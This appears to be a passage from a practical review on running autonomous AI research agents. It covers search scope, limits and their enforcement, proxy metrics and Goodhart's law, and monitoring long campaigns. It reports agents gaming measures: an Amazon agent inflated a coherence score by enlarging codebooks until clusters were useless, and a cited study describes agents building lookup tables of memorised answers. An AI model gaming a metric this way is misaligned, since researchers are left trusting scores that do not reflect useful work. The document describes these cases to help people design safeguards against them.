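Restricting an agent to tuning settings hurts results more on some problems than on others. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents built detectors for collisions in dashcam video. The agents could combine six pretrained vision models with different encoders, losses and training settings, which gave 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate. The choice of architecture explained 94 per cent of the variation in scores and the settings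 within an architecture explained 6 per cent, so agents that could only tune a fixed architecture would have been unable to explore most of that variation.

Yang and colleagues found almost the opposite in the DARTS space, where the architecture hardly mattered. The difference probably comes from which architectures people included in each search space. Li's space included vision models that were plainly bad for the task, which increases the share of variation that architecture explains. The designers of DARTS had already removed the weak options.

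An agent that may edit the whole training file can make changes that nobody listed in advance. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, asked agents to make a language model as small as possible without letting its score get much worse. One solution replaced eight separate layers with a single stored layer that the model applies eight times, with adjustable weights for each pass. The best program's model had 13.2 million parameters, down from 50.3 million at the start.

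Some changes need more than one file, such as the new answer-generating routine that the agent in *Athanor* wrote after reading the training software. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course by listing the files the agent may edit for each task. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that full access to files and a command line helped more than anything else they tested. But an agent can read and run a whole repository without permission to edit all of it.

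Agents often don't use the freedom they get. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* cites an earlier benchmark in which gains often came from tuning hyperparameters rather than from new algorithms, and the agents at Nokia Bell Labs did much the same. For most projects, it is sensible to start by letting the agent edit one training file. The researcher can let the agent edit another file when the log shows that a specific idea requires it.

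### Classical optimisers against code-editing agents

If agents spend much of their time adjusting numbers, a classical optimiser might do that part better. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Karpathy's task. Each method got 24 hours of GPU time, in five-minute runs, for each of three random seeds. The classical methods could change 14 settings that a script had extracted from the training file, within ranges that people chose. Some agents had the same 14 settings, and others could rewrite the whole file.

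TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator), one of the classical methods, sorts past trials into good and bad, then tries settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. CMA-ES, another classical method, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the trials that scored well.

| Method | Could change | Best val_bpb (lower is better) | Runs that ran out of memory |
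|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Training file | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Training file | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

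All the methods started from a score of about 0.991, so the settings-only agent barely improved on it. The agent stayed close to the starting point and moved about a seventh as far between trials as TPE did. It ran on a fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so we can't infer from this result how a stronger model would do with the same 14 settings.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents fall short of the best classical methods even when they can edit code. That conclusion is too strong for Opus 4.6, whose average was only 0.0002 behind TPE's. Results for the same method varied by ten times as much between seeds, so the two tied. The agents also had no tools and had to write out a complete new file each time, but the time limit excluded the language models' response time, which favoured the agents.

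The best method, Centaur, combines the two approaches. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30 per cent of trials a language model receives the CMA-ES proposal, the algorithm's current estimates and the recent results, and may substitute its own settings. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and the language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, Centaur did slightly better when the model reviewed 50 per cent of trials rather than 30 (0.9746 against 0.9763), but at 80 per cent it scored 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone.

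Chen and colleagues got a very different result from the same training task with newer models and other objectives. They set nine targets, such as the fewest parameters, the least memory or the shortest time to reach a given score, and allowed 100 experiments for each. TPE did worse on all nine than each of the six agent harnesses running on Claude Opus 5. When the target was the fewest parameters, for example, TPE got the model down to 26.4 million, while the agents reached between 13.2 and 17.8 million. The agents were less consistent with GPT-6 Astra, and two of the six harnesses ended with larger models than TPE had.

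The objectives probably explain much of the disagreement. Getting well-known settings right helps most in lowering the validation score in five minutes, and TPE is good at that. Shrinking a model to a quarter of its size requires restructuring it, which TPE can't do. The newer models must also have helped, though neither study separates the two effects. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) agrees with Ferreira's study. CMA-ES did slightly better on average than a language model at choosing numerical settings for XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, and found unusual combinations the model wouldn't have proposed.

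A researcher who can list the ten or so settings that matter and their ranges should therefore run TPE first, since it is free and hard to beat. Agents are worth paying for when an improvement is likely to need new code. After an agent has changed the architecture, it makes sense to rerun TPE, because the old settings may not suit the new model.

### Limits and how to enforce them

Researchers can impose a limit in three ways. The harness can reject any candidate that breaks it, the objective can include a penalty for exceeding it, or the program file can ask the agent to respect it. If memory is limited to 40 gigabytes, a harness that enforces the limit rejects a model that needs 45, however good its score. With a penalty of 0.001 bits per byte for each extra gigabyte, the same model incurs a penalty of 0.005, so the agent will keep it if it improves the score by 0.008. If the limit is only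 a sentence in the program file, it holds only if the agent remembers and obeys it.

A penalty makes sense when the researcher would accept a little more memory use for a better score. A hard limit is better when breaking it makes the result useless, for instance because the model no longer fits on the device. Written instructions cover what no script can check, such as a preference for simple code. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* reports that the wording of the instructions noticeably influenced what the agent did.

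A hard limit, either read-only files or a separate machine, should keep the agent from changing the evaluator or the data. In FML-bench, the framework runs every experiment and shows the agent only validation results. It scores the chosen program on the test set after the search ends. Before a campaign, researchers can test the limit in a minute by asking the agent to edit the evaluator and checking whether the edit fails.

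**Memory, latency and model size.** The evaluator can measure these on every run and mark a candidate as invalid. Chen and colleagues write their smallest-model task in this form:

minimise parameters(p)
subject to val_bpb(p) < 1.05, computation(p) ≤ 239.1 million operations per token, memory(p) ≤ 44 GiB

Here *p* is a candidate program. A program that breaks any limit can't win, so the agent can't shrink the model by ruining its predictions or by using far more computation.

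Agents will use whatever slack a limit leaves. When Chen and colleagues varied the quality limit, their simplest agent ended with 26.5 million parameters at a limit of 1.02, 18.9 million at 1.05, and 0.7 million at 2.0. The final scores were 1.0195, 1.0497 and 1.9963, each just inside its limit. It is therefore risky to set a generous limit and expect the agent to stay well clear of it, so the limit should be the worst value the researcher would accept.

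Rules about data and pretrained models can decide the outcome before the search begins. A new dataset cut Karpathy's training record by more than his agent's changes did, and all the top 100 experiments in Li's campaign used the same pretrained video model, V-JEPA 2. A researcher comparing training methods must keep the data fixed and should forbid outside models. A researcher who wants the best product can allow outside models but should list which ones, because of licences and because a pretrained model may already have seen the evaluation data. The surest way to enforce these rules is to cut off the agent's internet access and supply only the permitted files.

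A good rule is to have the agent test one idea per experiment, along with any settings that idea needs. If the agent changes three things at once and the score improves, the researcher can't tell which of them helped, and may keep a harmful change along with two good ones. But a limit of one change would be too strict, because some ideas only work with an adjustment elsewhere. A larger model, for example, may fail without a lower learning rate. No script can judge what counts as one idea, so the researcher has to put the rule in the agent's written instructions and check the log to see whether the agent followed it.

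### What a fixed time budget favours

A time limit is easy to enforce because the harness can stop the run, but it also affects which candidates win, as Karpathy's halved batch size showed. In a five-minute run, a model that takes twice as long per update gets half as many updates, so the limit favours small models, fast operations, and learning rates that start high and fall early.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that used training runs of 5 to 30 minutes to teach simulated robots to move. The agent considered a standard technique that replays the most useful past experiences more often, but dropped it after a quick test showed that choosing those experiences took 133 times as long as picking experiences at random. That was the right decision for such short runs, but it doesn't show whether the technique would have helped in a longer run or with a faster implementation.

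Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, measured how much a time limit can affect the results of tuning. They tuned networks to predict simulated sound waves in a maze, first with 12 hours per run and then with 36. With the longer limit, they selected a wider network that kept twice as many frequencies and trained with a quarter of the batch size and less than half the learning rate. Its error was 4.7 times lower. They trained each selected network only once, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck. They conclude that a time limit can't be treated as neutral, and they recommend stating it as part of the metric, as in "error after at most 12 hours".

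Limiting training by updates instead of minutes removes the advantage of fast code but still favors small models. *Pythia* (2026), on forecasting time series, compared five model sizes. The smallest did best with 10,000 updates per training stage, the next size up with 30,000, and the middle size with 50,000.

Programs that win short runs can also be tuned to the length of those runs. Chen and colleagues took six programs that agents had developed in ten-minute runs and retrained them for an hour. The six were ahead of the agents' starting program at first, in one case for about 51 minutes, but all were behind it by the end. The learning rate of one had dropped to 2 per cent of its peak after 27 minutes, so it learned little in the second half hour and finished at 0.9478 bits per byte, against 0.9295 for the starting program.

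The ideas from the short runs carried over to longer runs better than the programs did. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent the collected discoveries and let it combine and adapt them in hour-long runs, it reached 0.9112 with a model of the same size. So after a short-run campaign, it is usually worth keeping the structural ideas and retuning the schedule, batch size and learning rate at full length.

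Skipping that step doesn't always hurt results much. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) carried one training choice from a small budget to a large one instead of choosing again, and the test loss rose by only 0.002 to 0.003. Since the effect is hard to predict, a practical check is to retrain the current best candidate at a longer budget periodically during the campaign. If its lead over the baseline shrinks, the short runs are favoring candidates that learn quickly early on.

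### A sample program file

The invented program file below is for a model that recognises 20 spoken commands on a phone. The right-hand column explains each line and how the limits are enforced.

| Line in `program.md` | Note |
|---|---|
| 1. Lower `val_error`, the percentage of validation clips that the model labels wrongly. The baseline is 6.8. | One number, with a direction and a starting point. |
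| 2. Edit only `train.py`. You may change anything in it. | This sets the scope. The harness discards edits to other files. |
| 3. Do not edit `evaluate.py`, `prepare.py` or `data/`. | Hard limit: the files are read-only. Saying so saves the agent from trying. |
| 4. Use only the recordings in `data/train/`. No pretrained models. | Hard limit: the machine has no internet access and holds no other models. |
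| 5. Each run gets 10 minutes on one GPU. | Hard limit: the harness stops the run. |
| 6. The model must fit in 2 MB and take at most 20 ms per clip on the test phone. | Hard limit: `evaluate.py` measures both and returns INVALID instead of a score. |
| 7. Test one idea per experiment. You may adjust the learning rate or batch size if the idea needs it. | Instruction only. The researcher checks it in the log. |
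| 8. Before each run, commit your edit and write in `log.md` what you expect and why. | A reviewer can later tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. |
| 9. Keep the edit if `val_error` falls by at least 0.3. Otherwise revert it. | The acceptance rule. The baseline varied by 0.2 between identical runs, so smaller gains could be noise. |
| 10. Also keep an edit that shortens the code and does not raise `val_error`. | This stops the file from only ever growing. |
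| 11. If a run crashes, read the last 50 lines of the output. After two failed fixes, log the crash and move on. | This caps the time that one bad idea can waste. |
| 12. If raising a setting fails, try lowering it before you give up on it. | This guards against the batch-size mistake in *Bilevel Autoresearch*. |
| 13. Write the learning-rate schedule as a fraction of the run, not in minutes or steps. | The schedule then stretches when the run gets longer. |
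| 14. Already known: 12 layers gave an error of 5.9 but took 31 ms per clip. | A failed attempt, with the reason. The agent may find a faster way to get the same gain. |
| 15. Start with background noise in the training clips, cheaper convolutions, and the schedule. | Broad directions, with the details left to the agent. |
| 16. After every 20 experiments, run `long.sh` and log the result. Do not use it to accept or reject edits. | The script retrains the current best for an hour. The researcher compares it with the baseline's hour-long score of 6.1. |
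| 17. Stop after 100 experiments. Until then, do not wait for a reply. | The harness counts the runs. With five long runs, the campaign needs about 22 hours of training. |

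## Choosing the measure the agent will optimise

The sample program file starts with a single number, `val_error`, because an agent that keeps or reverts every change needs a yes-or-no answer to whether the new version is better. But most researchers care about more than one thing. A team that ranks search suggestions wants people to click on them, find what they were after and come back next week, without waiting for the page to load. When a change brings more clicks but a slower page, somebody has to decide how much delay the extra clicks are worth, and with an agent, the researcher has to put that decision into a formula before the campaign starts.

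Many aims also take too long to measure. To find out whether a change helps users, companies run an A/B test, which gives the old version to one random group and the new version to another. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a conversational assistant at Meta that each take seven days and share a limited number of slots. An agent can't try a thousand ideas that way, so it optimises a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what the researcher wants. One example is how well a model predicts clicks in old logs.

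Leaving the choice of proxy to the agent is risky. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent whose task called for a prediction error, but which instead measured how much the use of digital tools differs between British firms of different sizes. The agent did the statistics honestly and corrected one of its own assumptions, but its results could not answer the question.

### Why the best scores are the least trustworthy

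The harder people select on a proxy, the less reliable it tends to be as a measure of the real aim. This is Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart described in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, explains several ways it can happen, following an earlier paper by Manheim and Garrabrant.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A candidate that scores 3 points above average will then, on average, be only 1.5 points above average in true quality, with the rest due to error. The essay calls this regressional Goodhart. It exaggerates the winner's lead, but the top scorer still has the highest expected quality. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy and the aim are correlated over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, so a higher score can mean a worse candidate. This is hard to anticipate because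 the scores of ordinary candidates show little or no sign of it.

The danger depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a bell curve, the link between proxy and aim fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are more common than that, the top scores can correlate negatively with the aim. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reserves the word "strong" for the worst outcome, in which pushing the proxy to its maximum drives the aim to its minimum. The 2024 paper also derives a limit on how small a top fraction α one can safely select when large errors are possible:

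α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and aim. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A campaign that keeps the best of a thousand candidates selects the top 0.1 per cent, which requires a higher correlation still. The limit is cautious because many proxies have no such extreme errors, but a researcher rarely knows in advance whether a particular proxy has them.

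In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a language model write programs that find DNA motifs, the short patterns where particular proteins attach to DNA. During the search, the programs were scored on 15 synthetic test cases. Smith later scored many of them on 53 sets of real genomic data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

To find out whether long optimisation loops caused the bad winners, Smith looked at programs that the model had written independently, each in one shot. Two different prompts produced pools of 114 and 83 scored programs. Over most of the range, programs with higher synthetic scores also did better on real data. Above a synthetic score of about 0.87 this no longer held, because the top scorer in the larger pool did very badly on real data. Smith then simulated picking the program with the highest synthetic score from random samples of different sizes.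 In the pool of 114, the winner's real score fell as the samples grew, since a larger sample was more likely to include the bad program. In the pool of 83, the winner's real score rose and then levelled off.

One bad program caused the whole decline, so the result doesn't show that larger pools are generally worse. But one such program is enough to cause a decline, because choosing the top score will select it if the pool is large enough. The one-shot program that did best on real data (0.8757) had a synthetic score of only 0.8023, so anyone choosing by the synthetic score would have passed it over.

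Long loops could do more damage. In one run the synthetic score climbed past 1 (the scale allows this), while the real score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Smith also ran three open-source systems that evolve programs by mutation and selection. Their final programs had near-perfect synthetic scores butscored 0.58 to 0.60 on real data or returned no motifs. Programs from the middle of the same runs did well. Saving candidates throughout a campaign therefore makes sense, because an earlier one may work better on real data than the last.

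### Meta's change of objective

A proxy can also mislead over its ordinary range if it weights the wrong cases, as happened in a search-ranking campaign at Meta. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) had agents improve the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap the search bar, before typing. The system handles more than a billion requests a day.

The agents first optimised Click AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve for clicks, which is high when the model ranks the suggestions people click above those they ignore. They ran 64 experiments and kept 10, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to live users. The engineers traced the problem to direct navigation, in which someone is looking for one particular result, such as a page they visit every day. These clicks are very easy to predict and counted for too much in the score, so a model could score well by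 predicting them without making the other suggestions more useful.

The engineers replaced AUPRC with a weighted sum of two errors, where lower is better:

score = 0.3 × click NE + 0.7 × downstream NE

Downstream NE covers what people go on to do after the click. NE stands for normalised entropy, which *Kunlun* (2026), a paper on scaling up recommendation models, defines as follows:

NE = L / H

L = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)]

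H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

N is the number of cases, yᵢ is 1 if the user clicked (or took the downstream action) and 0 if not, ŷᵢ is the model's predicted probability of that event, and p is the overall rate. L is the model's average loss, the same kind of loss as in bits per byte, and H is the loss from always predicting the overall rate. A perfect model has an NE of 0, and one that does no better than always predicting the overall rate has an NE of 1. If people click on 10 per cent of suggestions, always predicting 10 per cent gives an average loss of 0.325 with natural logarithms. A model with an average loss of 0.229 then has an NE of about 0.70, close to where Meta's model started on clicks. AUPRC depends only on the order of the predictions, whereas NE also gets worse when the probabilities are too high or too low.

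The weights came from earlier experiments, in which online gains had correlated more strongly with better prediction of downstream actions than with better prediction of clicks. Li, Liang and Raj give no formula for deriving 0.7 and 0.3 from those results, so the weights look like an informed judgement rather than a statistical estimate.

Over 31 days the agents tested 1,097 candidates against the new objective and kept 325 that beat a threshold for random variation. The score fell by about 3.4 per cent, from 0.6611 to 0.6388. Downstream NE fell by 0.0273 and click NE by 0.0110, so the final model improved on both measures.

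The two largest gains came from changing how training handled the downstream labels. The agents reduced and then removed label smoothing, which blurs the yes-or-no labels, and gave the downstream task more weight. Blurred labels push a model towards probabilities that NE penalises, so some of the offline gain may come from fitting training more closely to the metric. Many of the other gains came from new architecture, including several ideas the team had never tried.

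A live A/B test of more than a week supported the result, with the new model raising search volume by 0.23 per cent, plus or minus 0.15. Li, Liang and Raj report only that downstream engagement moved in the right direction, although downstream prediction had 70 per cent of the weight. The test also showed that the suggestions took longer to appear, but Meta launched the model anyway. The objective had no term for latency, so the agents had no reason to avoid slow models. A latency limit in the evaluator would have exposed this trade-off during the campaign, while the agents could still look for faster designs.

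The share of candidates that the agents kept rose from 15.6 per cent under AUPRC to 29.6 per cent under the new objective, but the engineers made other changes too. They had the agents test about seven candidates at a time instead of one, replaced the full experiment history with shorter notes and a list of failed ideas, and allowed only one coherent change per candidate. Malformed output fell from 33.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Li, Liang and Raj say that this isn't a controlled comparison. Even without the other changes, the acceptance rates would be hard to compare, because one metric may be easier to improve than the other. The live test didn't compare the two objectives either, since it tested the final model against the existing ranker.

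The weights also decide which sacrifices the agent may make. Suppose a change lowers downstream NE by 0.010 and raises click NE by 0.020. The weighted score changes by

0.3 × 0.020 − 0.7 × 0.010 = 0.006 − 0.007 = −0.001

so the agent keeps it, even though click prediction got worse by twice as much as downstream prediction improved. With equal weights the score would have risen by 0.005 and the agent would have reverted the change. At 0.3 and 0.7, each point of downstream improvement can pay for up to 2.3 points of click deterioration. Before a campaign, it is worth working out this exchange rate for every pair of terms and asking whether anyone on the team would accept it.

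### Exploiting a measure without touching the evaluator

At Amazon, the agents' measure captured something the team did want, but there was a cheap way to raise it. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, used an agent to organise millions of books into a hierarchy. A model gives each book a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code belong to one broad cluster, books with the same first two codes belong to a narrower cluster inside it, and so on. The objective was weighted coherence:

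weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity between books in the same cluster at the first, second and third levels. The evaluator computes similarity by comparing the books' embeddings, each of which is a list of numbers that represents one book. The first level has the most weight because books share a first code more often than they share a longer sequence, and because that level best reflects the groups a customer would browse.

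The agent found that it could raise the score by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available to the model. More codes mean more clusters, each with fewer and more similar books. If the model splits a hundred thrillers into fifty pairs of near-identical books, average similarity goes up, but a customer who opens a cluster finds only two books. In Amazon's system, the deeper levels broke up into clusters of a single book, and the hierarchy was unusable.

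The team responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of cluster usability. It also tracked genre purity, or how far the books in a cluster share a genre. But in 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between these targets is built into the problem, and a researcher then designed a separate processing step outside the model. The conclusion is plausible, although another kind of model might still meet all three targets. The team would not have seen the conflict if the agent had reported only one measure.

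The best coherence score was 0.735, about double the 0.348 scored by a version that people had tuned over two or three days. Part of the early improvement came from enlarging the codebooks, the same change that later made clusters unusable, so the doubling probably overstates how much the hierarchy improved.

The agent could not edit the evaluator during any of this. That stopped it from changing how the code computed the score, but the codebook episode shows that it could still find candidates that scored well and were no use to anyone. The episode undercuts Chandran and colleagues, who cite the protected evaluator as one reason to trust their gains, on the grounds that the agent could not inflate its score by gaming the metric. Protecting the evaluator doesn't prevent memorised answers either, and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* cites earlier work in which agents built lookup tables of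 them.

The team also explained in the program file why each measure mattered, reported several measures to the agent, and had a person inspect the results between runs. These steps reduced the problem but didn't solve it, and the agent never checked whether coherence was the right target.

### Weighted sums, hard thresholds and trade-offs left to a person

A weighted sum is convenient because it ranks any two candidates, but it lets a large gain in one place pay for a serious loss in another. Thresholds prevent that. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes agents that improve recommendation models, uses both. Engineers fix a weighted score for the whole session, built from offline measures related to clicks and watch time. They also name a set of protected metrics, each with an allowed regression. If *T* is the current version and *T′* the candidate, *T′* can win promotion only if every protected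 metric *k* satisfies

qₖ × (mₖ(T′) − mₖ(T)) ≥ −εₖ

Here mₖ is the value of the metric, qₖ is +1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better, and εₖ is the loss the engineers will tolerate.

Alternatively, the harness can keep several candidates with different trade-offs for a person to judge. It discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. Here are three invented candidates for a search ranker like Meta's, with changes measured from the current version.

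| Candidate | Downstream NE | Click NE | Page delay | Weighted score (0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.010 | +0.020 | +1 ms | −0.0010 |
| B | −0.004 | −0.002 | 0 ms | −0.0034 |
| C | −0.012 | −0.005 | +15 ms | −0.0099 |

C wins under the weighted sum because the sum leaves out the delay. If the researcher allows click NE to rise by at most 0.005 and the delay by at most 5 milliseconds, A and C fail and B wins. The Pareto front contains all three, since each is better than each of the others on at least one measure. A person would probably drop A at once and then have to decide whether C's better predictions are worth 15 milliseconds of delay.

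Leaving the trade-off to a person works well at the end of a campaign or at a planned review, when there are a few good candidates and someone has time to look at them. It works badly inside the loop because the agent needs one version to build on next, and with five or six measures, almost no candidate is worse than a rival on all of them, so few can be ruled out. Thresholds give a candidate that narrowly misses a limit no credit for a huge gain elsewhere, and they don't reward improving a metric that is already within its limit. For most campaigns, a sensible choice is a weighted sum of two or three terms with thresholds on everything else, leaving a person to choose from the Pareto front only in the final decision.

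### Choosing and testing a measure

The researcher starts by listing the aims, including those that nobody is trying to improve but everyone would notice losing. The researcher then writes next to each aim how to measure it and how long the measurement takes. Such a list would have included latency at Meta and the number of books in a cluster at Amazon. The list also shows which aims have no quick measure and so need a proxy.

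The next step is to test the proxy on past decisions. Most teams have old changes for which they know both the offline score and the eventual result, so they can check how often relying on the proxy would have led to the right decision. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) develops this idea into a statistical method that uses a company's past A/B tests to find the best weighted combination of several proxies. A team without A/B tests can use any slower measure it trusts, such as full-length training runs or human ratings of old models.

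Li, Nath and colleagues tested two proxies for seven-day engagement, the outcome measured in A/B tests of Meta's assistant. The first was the raw score from a classifier that estimates from a conversation whether the user will return within six hours. The second was a composite of that score and other facts known before a test begins. They froze the composite, then applied both proxies to the next A/B tests. In 113 comparisons from eight experiments, the raw score got the direction of the effect wrong 31 times and the composite never did. The F1 score, which balances the share of predictions that were right against the share of real effects the proxy found, was 34.3 per cent for the raw score and 81.1 per cent for the composite.

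All 31 wrong calls came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers, and most of the correction came from giving the composite information on which model was in the higher tier. When both models were in the same tier, the composite scored 66.7 per cent and the raw classifier 63.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent's candidates are usually variants of one model, so the modest same-tier figures are the better guide for most campaigns.

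When a proxy fails this kind of test, Li, Nath and colleagues recommend looking for the cause in a fixed order. The first check is whether the thing the proxy predicts, such as a return within six hours, represents the real aim, because recalibrating at the end cannot repair a proxy that predicts the wrong thing. If it does, the next check is whether the score responds to real differences between candidates, and then whether the test cases and the averaging preserve those differences.

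Amudala (2026) notes in *PROXIMA* that a proxy can be sound overall but point the wrong way for some groups of users, so proxies should be checked separately for each important group. In 80 simulated A/B tests on advertising and video data, launch decisions based on early engagement matched those based on the true outcome 98.4 per cent of the time on average. Simulated tests on two datasets are weak evidence that a proxy will do as well elsewhere.

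The measure must pass a test on past decisions, but that isn't enough, because the record covers only changes that people thought of and an agent will look for others. Before the campaign, the researcher should therefore try to game the measure with absurd changes. Someone who had checked how the most extreme codebook would affect weighted coherence could have found Amazon's problem in an afternoon. Each trick found this way suggests a guardrail, which is a limit on another metric that the trick would violate.

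During the campaign, the log should record every component of the score as well as the total. In the worked example above, the total improved by 0.001 even though click prediction got worse, which is visible only in the components. One such trade may be fine, but twenty in a row would ruin click prediction while the total kept improving.

The researcher should write down beforehand what would justify changing the measure. Good reasons include a live test that contradicts the offline score, a protected metric that gets worse over several accepted changes, or top candidates that a person can see are useless. Without such a list, the researcher may be tempted to keep a bad measure because the chart looks good, or to switch to whichever measure favours the current best candidate. After a switch, the harness needs to rescore the baseline and the best earlier candidates under the new measure.

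### Connecting offline scores to live results

Meta's agents worked only offline, and engineers ran the A/B test at the end. At YouTube, agents also receive live results during the search. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops that share a record called the Experiment Journal.

In the fast loop, an offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score candidates on proxies. In the slow loop, an online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, moves the best into A/B tests, ends tests that no longer look promising, and writes the live results into the journal. The offline agent also reads those results, so it can avoid kinds of change that scored well offline but failed with users. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The guardrails, such as a 1 per cent limit on the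 rise of some metric, are only written instructions in the online agent's prompt.

The offline agent uses different proxies for different kinds of change. For a new optimiser or architecture, it compares validation loss, which is fair because the model is still predicting the same thing. Comparing loss is misleading when the agent changes the reward, the formula that defines what the model should predict. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction because its task is easier. For reward changes, the agent therefore uses a measure that doesn't depend on the reward, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time. The same precaution applies wherever an agent may edit the labels or the loss function.

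Wang and colleagues report seven improvements on YouTube's video watch page. Six significantly raised the main metric for that page, by 0.09 to 0.21 per cent, but only four significantly raised the metric for YouTube as a whole. One refinement of the architecture raised the page's metric by 0.12 per cent while the overall metric fell slightly, within the margin of error, so a live metric can also be a proxy. The results cover only changes that succeeded, and readers can't judge the offline proxies without knowing how many changes did well offline but failed online. For one task, tuning four settings of the reward, the online agent used only live tests. It found a good combination in two weeks, after people had tried for several months without success.

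Live results are noisy, and a team then has to decide how far to trust them over the proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works this out for A/B tests at Netflix, where the real aim might be whether subscribers stay. Most changes affect that too little for an ordinary test to detect. Chou combines the estimated effect on the proxy, P, with the estimated effect on the real aim, Y:

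Z = a × P + (1 − a) × Y

The best value of *a* depends on how closely the two effects were correlated in past experiments and on the size of the current test. With the values in Chou's simulations, the proxy gets about 93 per cent of the weight when each group has 1,000 users and about 11 per cent when each has 20,000. A team with a better proxy should run more tests with fewer users in each.

If the live result disappoints, the team still has to find out why. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts product rankings for the online shop Shopee. Over seven rounds in one country, the offline proxy for sales showed gains of 18.2 to 41.6 per cent, while the change in live sales ranged from a 3.6 per cent fall to a 9.2 per cent rise. Each live reading covered only three and a half hours of traffic, so some of the variation was noise, but the proxy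 was clearly too optimistic. The size and direction of the error also differed between sales, orders and advertising revenue, so no single correction factor could fix all three.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. If sales rise and advertising revenue falls, the proxy may have predicted advertising revenue wrongly, or the prediction may have been right but the penalty for losing that revenue too small. Their system corrects a wrong prediction by adjusting only the mapping from offline to live results, and a wrong penalty by adjusting only the penalties. People still set the objective and the limits, such as a fall of no more than 5 per cent in the measure for orders. A team can make the same check without automation if, before the live test, it wrote down how it expected each metric to change.

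## Steering a campaign that lasts days or weeks

Once an agent has an objective and limits, a researcher can leave it alone overnight at little risk. The risks add up over several weeks, because runs crash, the agent retries failed ideas, and it can spend days on changes too small to matter. So the researcher, or another agent in their place, has to watch for failures, record the campaign's findings, redirect a stalled search and decide when to stop.

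### Two campaigns at Amazon

Chandran and colleagues counted how often these problems occurred in two book-recommendation projects, which together took twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. The cheaper project was the one on the hierarchy of books, where the agent gamed the coherence score. Each of its roughly 150 experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU and cost about a dollar.

In the expensive project, the agent trained a model that takes a book a customer bought and picks the six most similar books. The objective, Recall@6, is the share of cases in which those six include the customer's next purchase. Each of the roughly 60 experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost hundreds of dollars, about 760 times as much as an experiment in the cheap project.

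| Problem | Expensive project | Cheap project | Amazon's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failures | 18% of experiments | 37% of experiments in the worst run | Check the code before the run, or revert it afterwards |
| Repeated tests of known failures | About 5 | At least 6 | Keep findings in a file that outlasts each run |
| Stagnation | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments | Suggest a new direction from outside |
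| Disregard for cost | No count | 10 experiments on one fruitless idea | Only partial: the check before the run |

In the worst run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluator received ten times as many book codes as before and couldn't process them within its 600-second limit. Nobody stepped in until all 11 had failed. A harness that paused and alerted someone after three identical errors would have prevented the other eight failures.

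Some failures don't produce an error. In the expensive project, a bug left all but one GPU idle while a job spent more than ten hours processing 70 million texts. To catch this kind of fault, someone has to check jobs that seem healthy. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes an hourly checklist that requires the agent to confirm which GPU each running job is using, whether its log has changed recently and whether it will finish on time.

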